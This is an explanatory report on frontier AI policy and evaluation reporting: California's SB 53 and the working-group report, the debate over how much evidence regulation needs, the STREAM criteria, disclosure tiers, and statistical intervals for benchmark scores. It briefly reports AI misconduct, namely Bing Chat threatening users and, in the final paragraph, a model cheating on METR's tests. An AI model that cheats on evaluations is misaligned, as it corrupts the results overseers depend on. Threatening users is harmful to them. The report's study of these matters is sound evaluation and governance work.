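A report without recommendations still reflects choices about what matters. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. A legislator who works on discrimination will find much less in the new edition, although nobody has shown that discrimination has become a smaller problem. Some passages also come close to advice. According to the executive summary, risks "must be effectively managed" if AI is to reach its full potential, and one of the summary's headings amounts to a recommendation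 for layers of safeguards.

The report centers on an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The report presents both dangers without saying which is greater. A technical institute can use it as a shared starting point, but a legislator who has to vote on a bill next week needs guidance from another source. In California, the governor had asked for something closer to advice.

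### The California report

In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most capable ("frontier") AI models. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. He asked three senior academics to lead a report on how the state should deal with AI, and their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

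The final version has 53 pages, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The two-page executive summary consists mostly of the eight principles, with a few sentences on each. The report states that it does not argue for or against any particular bill, but it does describe what a good law would contain, which makes it more useful to legislative staff than a summary of risks.

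Bommasani and colleagues accept more kinds of evidence than a medical researcher would. Because the science of testing AI is immature, they also draw on simulations, theory and the history of other industries. They point out that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. Their main historical examples are tobacco and oil companies that knew about dangers from their own research but publicly emphasised doubt. They conclude from these examples that governments need independent checks on what companies claim.

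The draft received more than 60 outside submissions, which the final report discusses in a four-page section. Some critics thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports voluntarily. Others wanted examples of policies that had failed. The report includes these objections, disagrees with many of them, and lists the changes made to each section. This lets legislators see the main objections before lobbyists raise them.

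### From the report to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Most of the report's recommendations have some counterpart in the law.

| Recommendation in the report | Provision in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish how developers identify and reduce risks | Large developers must write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" |
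| Publish security practices | The framework must cover cybersecurity |
| Publish tests done before release, and how independent any outside testers were | Large developers must publish summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Protection for certain employees |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | None |
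| Collect reports of harmful events, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public may report them |
| Publish where training data come from and how people use the models | None |
| Do not rely on computing power alone to decide whom a rule covers, and keep thresholds easy to update | Computing power combined with annual revenue, and a yearly review of the definitions |

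The match is close enough to suggest that the report influenced the law, and some documents support this. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that its amendments incorporated further recommendations from the working group. One amendment required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they had done about it. When Newsom signed the bill, his office also said that the law built on the report.

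The law itself gives the report a smaller role. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mentions it in a finding, alongside testimony from hearings, as a sign that AI models have advanced enough to pose a potential catastrophic risk. The finding credits the report with describing the problem but not with supplying the solution.

Much of SB 53 predates the working group's report. Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, which already included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. SB 53 included whistleblower protections before the draft report came out. It also creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed. The working group treated public funding for computing as outside its scope.

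The revenue threshold shows how loosely a law can follow a recommendation. The committee set it at $100 million and listed it among the amendments that followed the report's advice. The final law sets it at $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues called general thresholds based on company size undesirable, because a small company such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build an influential model. But elsewhere in the report they wrote that a revenue threshold might suit a legislature that wants to spare start-ups, so both the committee and a critic of the threshold could quote the report. The legislature accepted the critic's point in another finding, where it said that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

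It is therefore fair to say that the report influenced amendments to SB 53 and that legislators cited it as a reason for the law, but nobody can show that California would not have passed such a law without it. The report may have mattered most to Newsom, who had vetoed one bill for lack of evidence and could now sign another with the support of experts he had chosen. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits the experiments in which officials responded more to favourable politics than to a study's method.

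Authors who want to influence a bill can still learn from the text. The recommendations that reached the law tended to name something a company could publish or report. But the working group did not write clauses, so legislative staff had to supply the numbers and definitions. Two sentences of suggested wording on thresholds, with a reason for each, might have prevented the committee from citing the report in support of a rule that the report partly advises against.

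### How much evidence a rule needs

Newsom's veto was part of a wider argument about when governments know enough to regulate AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy. (Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report.) The researchers wrote that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

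Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies produce much of it and choose what to disclose. After its chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others. Past success can mislead too, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded.

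Companies also have a legal reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website that warns companies about employees who describe dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may show those emails to a jury. Unless the law requires documentation, a careful company may decide to write down as little as possible.

Their solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use, while process regulation limits how they go about it, such as by requiring them to test a model and publish the results. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is the reason to adopt a process rule. They list 15 process rules, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

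Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that documentation is a burden, and they reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. The first reply is weaker, because they call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible without measuring it, and a promise from three large companies doesn't show what the same work would cost a small one.

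Casper and colleagues also criticise the 17 researchers for leaving out company ties that five of them had. The article now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations, but it does not name them. Readers are entitled to know about such ties, but the argument for strong evidence may still be right.

The two sides partly agree. The 2024 article calls for strong evidence only before highly committal policy, and it also calls for incident reporting and research into transparency requirements. The California report cites both camps in support of rules that generate evidence. Bommasani and Casper served together in the writing group for the 2026 international report. The two sides disagree mainly about the political effect of calling for evidence. Casper and colleagues fear that opponents of regulation will use vague milestones to delay every rule, including those that impose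 little burden, and Newsom's veto gave them some reason to think so.

### Applying both positions to SB 53

SB 53 makes a good test because its transparency duties differ in how much they demand. All frontier developers must publish a few basic facts when they release a model, including the release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Publishing these facts takes little effort and commits developers to nothing, so neither side would ask for evidence before requiring it. The facts also provide almost no evidence about risk.

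Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, a published system card can meet this duty. A company that already writes good system cards therefore has little new work, but it can no longer choose to stop. The requirement is close to what Casper and colleagues want. The 2024 article gives no reason to oppose the requirement, because the company may still release the model whatever the results.

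The public may still learn less than the duty to publish suggests. SB 53 does not prescribe which tests to run, so results from two companies may not be comparable. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how long outside testers had access to a model and whether the developer paid them, but the law requires only general information about the role of outside evaluators. Because companies must publish their results, they might also choose easier tests, although the duty to maintain a framework makes it harder to avoid testing altogether.

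Developers may also remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Casper and colleagues had proposed that authorities receive the unredacted documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) similarly contrasts California with the EU, where developers send comparable information directly to regulators. California gives journalists and researchers more information, but a regulator may need the passages that the company removed.

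The frontier AI framework is harder to classify because it is a process rule that can become partly substantive. A large developer must describe its safeguards and its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then comply with what it wrote. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain threshold, the framework limits what the company may do as well as how it does it.

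California did not need strong evidence for that limit, because the company set it. This largely answers the concern about committing too early, but it also lets a company avoid liability by promising little. The company can also change its promises. DLA Piper (2025) notes that a developer has to publish and justify any "material modification" within 30 days, and that the law does not define the term. The public would learn that a framework had become weaker, and the law relies on journalists, investors and legislators to object.

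Both positions therefore support the transparency duties, though for different reasons. SB 1047 shows more clearly where they disagree. Its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was highly committal, and Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone such a rule. Its reporting duties were process rules, so they could have gone ahead in 2024. By vetoing the whole bill, Newsom also delayed these duties by a year, although they would have produced the kind of evidence the ban needed.

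Neither side says how much evidence would be enough for a ban. The 2024 article does not define a "high" standard, so no one can show whether a disclosure under SB 53 meets it. A researcher who briefs a legislator could fill this gap for a single rule by stating what kind of rule the evidence supports now and what result would justify a stricter one. For a release ban, that result might be a randomised study finding that novices complete a dangerous laboratory task far more often with the model than with internet search.

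By 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly anonymised reports on critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must also start its annual review of which models and developers the law covers.

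## STREAM: what an evaluation report must disclose

SB 53 doesn't specify which facts about a test a developer's published summary must contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a list for one kind of test. Its 28 criteria cover how to report a model's performance on a benchmark of chemical or biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It grew out of an earlier checklist by one of its researchers, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on drafts. It is a research proposal, not the work of a standards body, so nobody has to follow it.

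STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a system card can meet every criterion even if the test was poor, as long as outside readers can see what was wrong with it. The facts also have to be in the system card itself. A developer gets no credit, for example, for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. This helps a case officer, who would otherwise have to collect the evidence from several places.

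### The six groups of criteria

The first group links the test to a threat. The developer describes who might misuse the model, what kind of weapon they might build and which of the model's abilities would help them. The developer also includes a sample question with an answer, and states which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability. Without these facts, a reviewer can't tell whether a score is alarming. In one invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, because novices reach 60% on the same multiple-choice questions. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has those skills, but someone who reads "65%" with no explanation could easily take it for proof of danger.

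The report must also describe how the test was built and graded, including how many questions it had, what form the answers took, and who wrote the answer key. If people graded the answers, the report must describe their qualifications and state how often they agreed. If another AI model graded them, the report must name it and state whether anyone checked its grades. Without this information, a reviewer cannot distinguish the tested model's mistakes from the grader's. AI graders sometimes favour models from their own family, and an answer key that rejects correct answers in other units can make a capable model look weak.

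The criteria on elicitation cover the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the testers' prompts, tools and other methods. A model can score low because it didn't know the answers, because it refused to give them, or because the testers used poor methods, and each cause has different implications for safety. Reviewers also can't safely guess the effect of the safeguards, because on two tests of an earlier OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without.

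STREAM requires a suitable summary of the results, such as the average or best score, along with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether the developer chose the most reassuring conditions. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that averages 47.3% in the standard test but reaches 63.7% when the testers add supporting software, allow it more computing resources and keep the best of five answers.

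A score also needs a baseline, preferably the performance of human experts. In another of the invented examples, experts average 62%. If both examples came from the same test, the model would be either far below the experts or slightly above them, depending on which score the developer reported. The developer has to describe who the experts were, how much time they had and what tools they could use, because rushed or unmotivated experts make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without human scores must explain why it has none and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with its predecessors is risky because each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while the series moves past a dangerous level.

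The last group concerns interpretation. The developer states its conclusion about the risk, what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it had put those criteria on record before the test. It also predicts how the model's performance may improve in the next few months, states how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and describes any serious disagreement among them. Without this information, a reviewer can't tell whether any result would have led the developer to a different decision.

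### The template

McCaslin and colleagues also offer a three-page template, which consists mostly of sentences with blanks to fill in. A developer completes the first part once for all its chemical and biological tests, giving the threats, the model versions, the usual elicitation methods and the overall conclusion. The second part covers a single benchmark, and the developer repeats it for each one. For the invented test in which a model looks for faults in failed experiments, some of that second part might read:

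> The test consisted of 100 accounts of failed experiments, and we used all of them. Two biologists wrote the answer key and a third checked it. We tested the final model with its safeguards switched off. It found the fault in 45 accounts when we asked a plain question, and in 62 when we added a search tool and allowed several attempts. Ten biologists with internet access found the fault in 55 on average.

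An entry like this is easy to write if the developer has kept proper records. If an outside firm ran the test, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that it fill in the parts it knows best. But the template suits technical reviewers better than legislators, because it puts the conclusion after the threats, the model versions and the elicitation methods.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the system cards of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because each was among the most detailed of the time, so the average system card was probably worse. All three were published before STREAM, so none of the companies could have been trying to follow it.

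For most benchmarks, two of the three analysts separately judged whether the system card satisfied each criterion fully (1 point), partly (half a point) or not at all. All three then discussed the differences, occasionally settling them by majority vote, and gave the companies a chance to object. The analysts had all helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral about their value.

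Under STREAM's rule, a system card that falls short on any applicable criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to examine the tests independently. All three cards fell well short. The o3 card at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude card did so for at most 11 of 23 on any benchmark, and the Gemini card for at most 5 of 19.

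The companies had different gaps, though. Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria after combining those that are alternatives, such as the ones for human and automatic grading. Each of 16 criteria was at least partly satisfied by one or more cards, and eight of these were fully satisfied. A company could therefore have improved its reporting a lot just by copying its competitors. The clearest case is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting virus experiments, which all three companies used in some form.

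| Item | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question from any benchmark | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Concrete results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Some of the items missing from all three cards are harder to supply than others. Elicitation details may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. A sample question is much easier to supply, and OpenAI had published a redacted one in an earlier study. Anthropic gave a threshold for each benchmark but did not say what combination of results would put the model at a higher risk level.

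The o3 card shows how much an answer format can matter. On the virology test, OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the benchmark's developer, SecureBio, ran its preferred format, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out. But a reader of the card had no way to know that the easier format might fail to show a difference between the models.

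Reed and colleagues also added published expert scores to Google's results, which had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Compared with the experts, the model did better on three of six tests and may have been level on the other three. Reed and colleagues acknowledge under their chart that the comparison is flawed, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and the model took the easier one. Their paper also gives three different numbers for the criterion on sample questions, a small mistake that would send an official to the wrong line of the checklist.

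It is unclear whether anyone has scored later system cards in this way, or whether a second version of STREAM exists. McCaslin and colleagues planned to update it and expected it to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their scores describe reporting in spring 2025 and shouldn't be quoted as evidence of current practice.

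Scoring by hand is slow, and machine-readable evaluation cards could speed up part of it. Such a card puts facts like the model version, the number of questions and the comparison score into fixed fields, so software can find empty fields and compare many reports at once. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardised reporting, draws on a review of 68 papers about poor evaluation reporting and its consequences. A regulator with cards for every model could quickly list every test without a human comparison. Somebody would still have to read the entries, because software that only looks for empty fields would not detect that the human experts had taken a different test.

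### What the Canadian guidance and AEF-1 add

STREAM covers one kind of test in one field. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is meant for evaluations of every kind. It is part of a 2026 series of posts from the international network of government testing bodies, and it proposes five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that deals mainly with the evaluator's independence. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard.

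| Item | STREAM | Canadian guidance | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, model version and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Yes | No | No |
| Time to consider the results, and disagreements about them | Yes | No | No |
| Languages and date of the test questions | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator's ties to the developer | Partly | Yes | Yes, including funding |
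| Whether the evaluator had enough access | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluator's control over analysis and wording | No | No | Yes |

All three also let evaluators withhold dangerous details. The Canadian institute pays the most attention to whether a result applies in other settings. It wants evaluators to state whether a test represents an ordinary user, a specialist or a criminal who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways. It also notes that answers can depend on place and time, as with a question about the current prime minister of Canada.

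STREAM's main gap is that developers don't have to disclose who paid for the evaluation or who could change the text, although they must give the affiliations of the people who wrote the answer key or graded the answers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what outsiders test, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. All four researchers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have a stake in the subject, but SecureBio's rules address the same problems. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on the results. Developers can read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the deletion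 affects the conclusions.

These rules matter more now that outside evaluators are starting to work inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over publishing findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests contract terms, including a duty to disclose financial and personal conflicts, and a requirement to rotate evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

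An evaluator can cover much of this in a sentence or two: "The developer paid for the computing costs and read a draft of this report. At its request we removed two technical details, which do not affect our conclusions." A case officer needs those facts to decide how much to rely on the report, and cannot work them out from the test results.

### What to withhold, and from whom

Evaluators who test for weapons knowledge cannot publish everything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information by who should receive it. The forum is an association of AI developers that includes all three companies Reed and colleagues examined.

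| Tier | Who receives the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, models tested, a sample question, main results, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted recipients, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Only those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test questions |

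Under the tiers, a sample question should be public, with dangerous details such as the name of a virus removed. None of the three system cards includes one, and this omission is hard to defend as a security measure because the companies' own association recommends publishing a sample question.

The forum is more cautious than McCaslin and colleagues about publishing elicitation details. STREAM gives full credit only for a detailed public description or, if the details are sensitive, for confirmation by an independent body. The forum found too little agreement among experts to put these details in the public tier. It suggests that a developer might publish how many hours its staff spent on elicitation, or which general techniques they used. This helps somewhat, because a reviewer will trust a low score more after 500 hours than after five. But hours are a poor measure of skill, and the reviewer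 still can't repeat the test.

STREAM handles sensitive details through attestation, in which the developer shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement about them in the system card. Readers then have to trust the third party instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the third party has the staff to check the work and the freedom to criticise it. A useful statement would describe what the third party examined and what it could not confirm. Government bodies may have their own legal powers, and an industry association's tiers don't determine what the EU AI Office may see unredacted.

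The forum also lets the tier depend on the results. If a test shows that a model can be exploited, the evaluator may have to keep the model's name private until the developer fixes the weakness, or for a set period such as 12 months. If a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the public may learn little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want fuller disclosure for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since there is less to hide and outsiders need the details to check the claim.

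That is reasonable for preventing misuse, but it leaves the public with the least information about the most dangerous models. It can also reveal the result, because if a developer that normally publishes full details publishes only a risk level, attentive readers will guess why. Developers could reduce the problem by deciding before the test what they will publish in either case, and by sending the full report to the same government recipients whatever the outcome.

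### Form without substance

A checklist can encourage developers to fill in boxes instead of running better tests. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, a developer has to describe the expertise of the people who wrote the test items, and a general paragraph on how it built the test isn't enough. They also had five people use a late draft of STREAM to score two system cards, and clarified the criteria where needed.

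A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a developer did much checking, because it can get full credit for explaining why it did not check an automatic grader or try other test conditions. Each criterion is worth one point, so reporting the number of questions counts as much as reporting what evidence would have changed the developer's mind. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and outsiders often can't verify whether those circumstances hold. The Canadian institute warns that rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming, and UK AISI lists how flexible report templates should be among the questions that the international network has left open.

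The total score is therefore a poor measure of safety, and a regulator who rewarded high scores would probably get longer system cards and few better tests. The individual criteria are more useful. When a system card admits that nobody compared the automatic grader with a human one, a case officer knows what to ask next. The officer may not realise there was anything to check if the card omits the subject. This benefit is modest and depends on somebody at the regulator knowing what to do with the answer.

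### Keeping the test usable

Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, a problem called contamination. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers, and the test no longer measures how it would handle new problems. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to withhold a large share of each test, because developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. How much to withhold is still disputed.

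The private questions also help to detect whether a model has trained on the published ones. If it solves 80% of the published questions but only 60% of equally difficult private ones, it probably has. SecureBio runs this comparison regularly. It also puts canary strings (unique sequences of characters that make leaked copies easy to find) in its tests. It gives developers only summary results so that they can't train their models for particular tasks.

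None of this justifies leaving out the facts that STREAM requires. The number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the expert scores reveal no answers, and one sample question exposes very little of the test.

Running the test is a greater risk, because evaluators who use a company's servers normally send it their questions in readable form. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which the auditing organisation AVERI tried to avoid this by testing a Gemini model on questions that Google could not see. The auditors could not see Google's confidential material either, but they still had to rely on Google for parts of the process.

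## NIST's draft practices: how to report a test score

An official may still not know what a score of 83% means, even if the system card contains every fact on STREAM's list. The score may apply only to the questions in the test, and a rival model's 87% may be due to greater ability or to chance. CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, addresses these problems in NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which it released as a draft in January 2026.

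The practices in NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* are voluntary. CAISI wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, but it also asked for comments from people who only read the results, such as procurement specialists. The draft follows the order of the work: choosing a benchmark, running the test, then analysing and reporting the results.

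The part on analysis and reporting has three practices, which researchers at Princeton University discuss one by one in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In Practice 3.1, on statistics, CAISI names two sources of chance variation: a model may answer the same question differently on another run, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. CAISI also warns that the analysis may miss other influences, such as the format of the prompt. In Practice 3.2, on sharing details and data, CAISI suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each question as well as the total. In Practice 3.3, it asks for qualified claims, meaning conclusions that go no further than the test allows. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, summarises the advice as giving confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding overgeneralising.

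NIST does not seem to have published a final version of AI 800-2, so anyone who cites it in a filing should call it a draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still links to the January draft. NIST has since put out drafts on other subjects. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a general method for designing assessments. On 24 November, the centre, now called CAISSI, asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

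### Two meanings of accuracy

NIST has complained that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) addresses one common case by separating benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all similar questions.

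Suppose the invented laboratory from the first section tests a newer model on its 100 accounts of failed experiments. The model finds the fault in the same 83 accounts on every run. Its benchmark accuracy is 83%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because another 100 accounts might have included more of the kind it misses, and repeating the same test won't reduce that uncertainty. Extra runs do help when a model's answers vary between runs.

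Officials almost always want the generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy on similar questions, because people who misuse a model won't be asking it the benchmark's own questions. Estimating it requires assuming that the benchmark's questions resemble a random draw from some wider field. Benchmark writers often pick questions because they are difficult or because they are easy to grade, so an author should say what "similar questions" covers.

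Keller and colleagues also recommend an unfamiliar tool for the analysis, the generalised linear mixed model. This is a statistical model, not an AI model, and it estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, which uses the odds of a right answer against a wrong one:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

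The method is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions.

Keller and colleagues tried the mixed model on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's summary of the study, *New Report*, shows that the choice of method hardly changed the scores on GPQA-Diamond but did change the intervals. The usual calculation, which averages the scores on all the questions and divides their spread by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. For generalised accuracy, the usual intervals were valid, but the mixed model's were narrower. Some pairs of models may also differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy,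 so a claim that one model beats another can be right or wrong depending on which accuracy the author means.

The narrower intervals require extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can only partly check. The simple calculation will usually be enough for a small laboratory with one model and one test. The mixed model is more useful for learning about the test. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. A statement that a model "solves questions rated as expert level" may therefore give an official less information than it seems to.

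The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. Their results on the table task varied more between questions than on the logic task, but less between runs of the same question. A developer could look for the types of table question that cause trouble and warn users about them. On the logic task, one correct answer is weaker evidence that a model will answer the same question correctly again.

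### An interval for one score

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the 95% confidence interval for 83 correct answers out of 100 as 74% to 89%. Authors can check this with a calculator. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, is

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.0376, or about 3.8 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.4 points, and so a range of about 76% to 90%. This shortcut becomes less reliable as a score approaches 0% or 100%. The institute's figures match a better method, the Wilson interval:

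(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.83, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the interval is 74.5% to 89.1%. It extends further below the score than above it because scores vary more by chance when the true rate is near 75% than when it is near 90%.

The laboratory needs about four times as many questions to halve the width of the interval. With 332 correct answers out of 400, the interval would be 79% to 86%.

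### An interval for a difference

Suppose that model A finds the fault in 83 accounts and model B in 87. The interval for B is 79% to 92%, which overlaps with A's. The Canadian institute uses these two scores to warn that, when intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better. Its conclusion is right for these numbers, but overlap is a poor test, and the comparison should rest on the interval for the difference between the two scores.

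If each model had its own random sample of questions, the standard errors of 3.8 and 3.4 points would combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(3.76² + 3.36²) = 5.0 points

The margin is 1.96 times that, or 9.9 points, so the interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −6 to 14 points, which means Model B could be somewhat worse than Model A or a lot better.

Checking for overlap amounts to adding the two margins together, as if chance had pushed one score as far down and the other as far up as it plausibly could, which rarely happens. With scores of 79% and 91%, the intervals of 70% to 86% and 84% to 95% overlap, but the interval for the difference is 2 to 22 points, which excludes zero. A company that judged its new model by overlap could report "no significant change" when the model had become more capable.

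Both models normally answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. The laboratory needs to know how the answers match up:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 81 | 2 |
| A wrong | 6 | 11 |

The 92 accounts on which both models succeed or both fail don't favour either. The difference comes entirely from the other eight, and its standard error is

√(6 + 2 − (6 − 2)²/100) / 100 = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

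The interval is now about −1.5 to 9.5 points, which still includes zero but is little more than half as wide as before. With 400 accounts in the same proportions, the paired interval would run from about 1 to 7 points and show that B is better. The interval calculated for separate samples would still include zero.

Pairing helps because some questions are hard for every model, and comparing two models question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty. This can't be done from two overall percentages, which is a practical reason for CAISI's suggestion to report results for each question. If those results aren't public, a technical institute might ask the developer for them in confidence.

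### When nothing went wrong

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. Suppose the laboratory sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. The shortcut formula gives a standard error of zero and seems to prove that the model never fails. A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

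p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

A model that complies with one dangerous request in a hundred would pass this test about 5% of the time. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At a 1% failure rate, a service that receives 100,000 such requests a year would have 1,000 failures.

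The limit holds only if the 300 requests are independent. If they are ten requests in thirty wordings each, and all wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the laboratory has run only ten trials, and the limit rises to about 26%. A random sample of requests, however large, also doesn't represent an attacker who keeps looking for a wording that works.

### When the scoring rule decides the score

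None of these intervals accounts for how the evaluator scored the answers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of the tests. The time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR called none of the figures robust.

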